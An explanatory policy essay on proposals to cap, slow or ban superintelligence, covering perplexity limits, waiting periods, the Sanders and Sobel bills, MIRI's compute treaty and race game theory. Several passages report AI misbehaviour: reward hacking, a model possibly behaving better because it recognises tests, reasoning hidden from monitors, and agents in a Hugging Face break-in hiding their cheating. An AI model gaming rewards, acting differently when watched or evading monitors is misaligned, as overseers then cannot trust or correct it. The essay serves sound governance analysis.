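OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), eight days before the statement. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. According to 机器之心, he also thinks perplexity is useful because it sums up broad ability in one number and, unlike most tests, stays informative once models get good at it. Developers can measure it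 after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own.

Perplexity also has an advantage over compute, which many existing laws use as their measure. A developer with better algorithms can reach the same ability with less compute, as Anthropic did with its recent models, but the model's perplexity would still reflect the improvement.

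### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of his own company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

First, loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts, compare each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where higher is better. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses are comparable only within one company.

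| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A ban on losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

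A limit on loss could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). Ivanov treats halving the pace as the most a cap could achieve, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Under a real cap, those companies would also put more money into methods it didn't cover.

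Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it should. Under a cap, they would benefit from making their models appear less capable, whereas on most measures they have reason to exaggerate. A company could raise its loss without weakening the finished product by changing the last phase of pretraining or by training the model on another objective alongside prediction. This would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on a general capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results. Even honest companies would struggle to agree on a common limit because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss scores also depend on the training data and on how each company splits text into tokens.

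The third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe, because companies would rely on smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of different tasks, and a mistake in how one task gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan also published results from an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls these results preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, which may be why it behaved better.

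OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. This is the strongest reason for a cap on loss, since the first threshold in OpenAI's plan depends on monitoring. Kaplan answers that AI systems that monitor other models will also improve. They may, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down, so it would have to find problems in the model's actions or internal workings.

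Kaplan's first two objections seem to rule out using perplexity as the only limit, but they don't show that it is useless. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be much harder to game than a single number, but it would also give companies more to argue about when the measures disagreed.

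### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei wants to control the speed of self-improvement directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit the models to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its training, internal use or release.

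The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei is concerned about "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer in 2025, has also doubted that people could control unlimited self-improvement. But AI already writes code and filters data for its successors, so a law has to separate ordinary assistance from a process that people no longer direct. With a waiting period, the law doesn't have to define that boundary exactly.

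In the earlier example where each doubling of AI's ability takes 70% as long as the last, 20 doublings take just under 40 months. If a company had to pause for 75 days between doublings, 20 doublings would take about 87 months. More importantly, doublings would always be at least 75 days apart, so progress could not become arbitrarily fast.

A real company would not stop during the wait, because its staff and older models would keep working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accounts for this and finds much smaller effects. He estimates, with great uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait, because he thinks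 making superintelligence safe will take many years.

Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits, if they continued throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. This delay is so short because the company's research continues in the meantime.

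### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, for instance by making it expensive for new competitors to enter. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. Amodei had already written in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic has campaigned for regulation even when this brought charges of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

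Some details fit the charge. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a lower compute threshold in laws on large developers, 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. The change would cover more of Anthropic's own models, but it could also cover smaller rivals that can less easily afford audits and legal advice. A law that slowed every leading company equally might also protect those already ahead.

Other details count against it. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for one weak national law to replace stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it obeyed. Amodei opposes both. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. The waiting period would also be hardest on whichever company had the most capable model.

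Critics on the other side also doubt Anthropic's sincerity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that an earlier Anthropic proposal for slowing AI was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". A 14-day wait does little to refute this. But a rule can be useful even if the company proposing it also benefits. The better test is whether the rule would ever stop that company from doing something it wanted to do.

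### A safeguard or a schedule?

A limit that rises over time works as a safeguard only if a company can fail the test and then has to stay at the current limit. OpenAI's limit meets this condition as worded, because each increase depends on evidence that the company's safeguards are good enough. But a company that has spent billions of dollars on a finished model has a strong reason to find its own evidence sufficient, so in practice the limit would do little to restrain it unless an outsider judged the evidence.

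OpenAI would let the limit rise as human abilities grow, but AI itself makes people more capable. Suppose the limit is twice the ability of a person using the best available tools, and each new model makes its users 50% more capable. Every release would then raise the limit for the next one by 50%, even if nobody had learned anything about safety. A limit based on what people can do without AI would avoid this.

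Amodei's waiting period is closer to a schedule, since it ends after 60 to 90 days unless the agency extends it. The safeguard in his plan is the government's power to block a model, and the wait gives evaluators a short time to help it judge whether to use that power. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's 14 days and a 60-day wait would both have ended before the team finished, and a 90-day wait would have left 13 days for a decision.

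OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company will sometimes stop without a law requiring it to, at least after a frightening incident. It is less clear who could make an unwilling company stop. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI, and admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this. Its 2026 statement again leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and still doesn't say who would enforce the decision.

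## Could superintelligence be banned, and would rivals comply?

The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

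The Statement calls for a long pause, not a permanent ban, but its conditions for ending the pause would be hard to meet. It doesn't say who would judge whether a scientific consensus on safety exists, or what share of scientists would be enough. AI researchers are clearly nowhere near such a consensus now, since their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is 18%.

### Two bills

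In September 2026, lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the American bill on 23 September. They had announced it three weeks earlier, citing the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in that attack and tried to hide their cheating.

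The table compares the American bill with ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft on which Sobel's bill is based. The details of the American bill come from Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and the sponsors' summary.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
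| Earlier stages covered | Any system with one of six "precursor" traits | Automated AI research, and work meant to improve skills such as hacking and manipulation |
| Pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new federal department has staff and rules | None |
| Maximum penalty for a person | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | "Corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving it | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

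The British definition covers AI that could threaten the state, regardless of how its abilities compare with people's. A program that proved theorems better than any mathematician would be legal if it posed no such threat, while a narrow hacking program that could disable the police might count as superintelligence. This fits the harm that supporters of a ban fear. But nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so the draft relies on earlier signs.

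Those signs are skill at attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. If a company's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of creating superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had handled the risk unreasonably. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, so nearly every new frontier model could trigger the presumption.

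Neither bill is close to becoming law. Sobel used a procedure that lets an ordinary MP make a short case for a new law. Such bills very rarely pass, but Sobel has written that this one will at least "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill. The government refused, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower national security measures.

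The American bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It will also lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

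### Does the American ban reach general AI?

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. Matching humans is the standard for general AI, the second generation, so this wording would have banned that too. It also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

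By Stan's account, the bill they introduced three weeks later is narrower, because a system has to beat human performance, not just match it. Even so, "most domains or tasks" is a much lower standard than researchers use for superintelligence. Suppose a system is slightly better than a typical adult at 60% of tasks and worse at the rest. The ban applies if the comparison is with typical adults, although the system may not qualify as general AI, but the system is far below the threshold if the comparison is with the best experts.

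The bill's list of precursor traits matters more than its definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's text, which forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including a system's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

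Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors' statement in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" supports this, as does METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. The bill may allow a program that reads X-rays, but the leading general-purpose models probably have several of the banned traits.

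*Reason* treats this breadth as a defect. Supporters can answer that banning a superintelligence once it exists would be too late, so the law has to apply earlier. This is a good reason for a broad ban, but voters should know that the ban would also apply to present systems.

ControlAI's draft is more precise about AI research. It bans automated research when AI shapes the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. An engineer could still have AI write the code for an experiment they designed, but a company could not let AI agents choose and run their own experiments on new models. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that improves AI, which he thinks might win Republican votes. That bill would also need to specify which research it bans, because the present bill, as Reason notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never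 defines it.

### Banning a machine that nobody has built

Yann LeCun has compared banning superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. No jet engine ran until 1937, so nobody in 1920 could have written sensible safety rules for one. The comparison is a fair argument against writing detailed rules for a machine whose design is unknown.

It is less convincing as a reason to wait until the machine exists. Aircraft became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and later designs avoided it. If MIRI is right, a failed superintelligence would leave nobody alive to investigate. The date also matters, because Lifland and colleagues expect an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, 2026 resembles 1936 more than 1920.

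Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues that superintelligence should be banned because nobody knows how to control it and a mistake could be permanent. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with three colleagues, proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years and use the time to build the institutions and science they would need to control it. In the meantime, they would ban AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment, but people could keep using safer systems.

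Countries have agreed to give up technologies before. Many ban human reproductive cloning, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. But cloning people offers a country little advantage over its rivals. Biological weapons are a closer parallel. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need a way to detect violations.

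### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for catching them comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would limit how much compute anyone could use to train a model:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
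| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict enough to stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using the existing models. The pause in the American bill starts at ten times MIRI's upper limit, and Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

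The coalition would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore work without inspectors and would be very unlikely to break the main limit.

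A government could cheat by hiding many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could reach 10^24 FLOP in two weeks, if engineers could link them efficiently. The plan therefore depends on finding nearly all the world's AI chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing ones by combining sales records, electricity use, whistleblower reports and surprise inspections.

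Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing, since the coalition would allow people to run existing models but restrict the training of new ones. At first they would need constant physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices built into the chips could later do most of this checking and allow a wider range of safe uses.

Limits on chips alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10^25 FLOP does today, which is close to the scale of Anthropic's recent models. The draft therefore also restricts research that would improve AI algorithms or make cheating harder to detect.

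Limits on research are the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, whereas a large data centre uses as much electricity as a town. The coalition would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers, and could easily miss a small, loyal team. But a secret discovery would be less useful without a large number of chips to exploit it, so limits on research and limits on chips support each other.

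Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It could also give authoritarian governments new opportunities, although they thought the present course was worse in this respect. They judged their plan technically sufficient "if implemented today" but admitted that governments lacked the will to adopt it.

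A year later, the technical case is weaker too. The plan was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research, but the models that people could keep using under it now do a growing share of that research. An agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to limit how AI companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

### If one country stops

Most critics of a ban doubt that it is feasible. They argue that if the United States stopped, China would build superintelligence instead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this argument soon after the Statement appeared, pointing to Alibaba's investment plans. According to Roussel and colleagues, it said a ban by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

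Scher and colleagues accept much of this argument. They estimate that an American halt would delay superintelligence by only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. But this is an argument only against stopping alone. Whether rivals would keep an agreement to stop together depends on what each would gain by breaking it.

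Roussel and colleagues model this as a game between two countries, each of which either races or pauses. A country that wins the race safely gets 1. One that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a superintelligence escapes control, both countries get −C. A country's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

Here s is the chance that the country's superintelligence is safe if it wins, and r is the same chance for its rival. Each chance is 1 if that country pauses, which slows it down, and 0.85 if it races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chances of winning depend on which country is ahead, what each one chooses and how uncertain the technology is.

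Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 in the model). If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time. With C at 1, its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57. The full set of payoffs for one country is:

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
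|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better for each country whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 0.28 instead of 0.50. The critics are right in this case. When C is 5, each country should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. Trust decides the outcome when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9.

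With these settings, C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing to the rival, relative to how much worse losing is than winning. A leader who thinks foreign domination is nearly as bad as extinction has a low C and will race. One who thinks a country can recover from defeat but not from extinction has a much higher C. Leaders act on what they believe, so better evidence about the danger could change their choices even if the danger itself stayed the same.

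A smaller prize for winning also makes a pause easier to keep. If the loser shares some of the benefits, so that W falls from 1 to 0.7, the dividing lines drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A believable promise to share medicines and other benefits could therefore help an agreement last. More uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because neither country can be confident that it would win a race.

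Suppose one country has a large lead and would win 90% of the time if both raced or both paused. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader does best by pausing, but the weaker country does best by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. An agreement would then have to offer the weaker country something in return for pausing.

The model is more useful for analyzing a slowdown than a ban. A country that "pauses" in the model keeps developing superintelligence with perfect safety and can still win, so a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each side. Nobody would win under a lasting ban, and the model doesn't include a value for that outcome. It also leaves out verification. When C is 5, the outcome depends on whether each country believes the other has stopped, which MIRI's inspectors are supposed to settle.

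Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the safety institutes that followed it and an executive order by President Biden. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. Roussel and colleagues also point out that a country isn't a single player, since a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the long-term national interest.

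### Deterrence, war and a slower race

Rivals might restrain each other without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the country's data centres. A country that expected this would have much less reason to seek dominance.

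In Roussel and colleagues' game, the threat of sabotage wouldn't have to be very reliable to deter racing. When C is 1, racing against a rival that pauses yields a payoff of 0.57, and pausing yields 0.50. If sabotage had a 13% chance of stopping the racer and leaving it with nothing, racing would have a lower expected payoff than pausing. This assumes that sabotage doesn't reduce the attacker's own payoff and never leads to war, which is far too optimistic.

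Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to worry that AI could lead to war. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so rivals may disagree about which is stronger, and each may expect to win. A secret cyberattack could also weaken a country's defences without its knowledge. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis. They might also hand launch decisions to AI to react faster, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its own.

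These problems are serious for deterrence by sabotage. Rivals would have to recognise a dangerous project early, but even METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and a foreign spy agency would know much less. If it overreacted to an ordinary commercial project, it might attack a nuclear-armed country's data centres.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: it could lead to war, a rival could win, or everyone could lose control of the result. They also question whether China is racing, since it "does not yet appear bent on" reaching superintelligence first. If it is not, an American effort to win could push it to start. The evidence about China is mixed. Alibaba has openly made superintelligence its goal, but that does not show that China has a national programme to build it. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety on its own while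 seeking cooperation.

Rivals could instead agree to slow development. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses "Plan A" for a strong international agreement that would let developers slow down for perhaps ten years and invest heavily in safety. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, uses the same label. Such a plan suits rivals' incentives better than a permanent ban does, because each side can still hope for the benefits later. Ten years is also close to the best delay for people now alive in Bostrom's model when the model uses a realistic death rate.

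A slowdown still needs much of the verification that a ban does, and some of it would be harder. Inspectors who found a large training run would know that someone had broken a ban, but under a slowdown they would also have to judge whether a permitted run was too fast or too risky.

### Where governments stood in early December 2026

None of the three governments most involved in the debate supported a ban. In the United States, Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

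Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026).

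The United States and China have a starting point. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Both would help build trust, which matters most when each side would stop if it believed the other had. But reporting an accident is far easier than letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre, which neither government has publicly offered to do.

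Britain has gone furthest in seeking an international agreement, though not a ban. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

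All three governments can support "human control" because the phrase doesn't commit them to stopping anything. OpenAI also uses it while trying to build superintelligence. The Manchester Compact can be judged by whether it says what a country must do when a company can't show that it would keep control, and who is allowed to check this.
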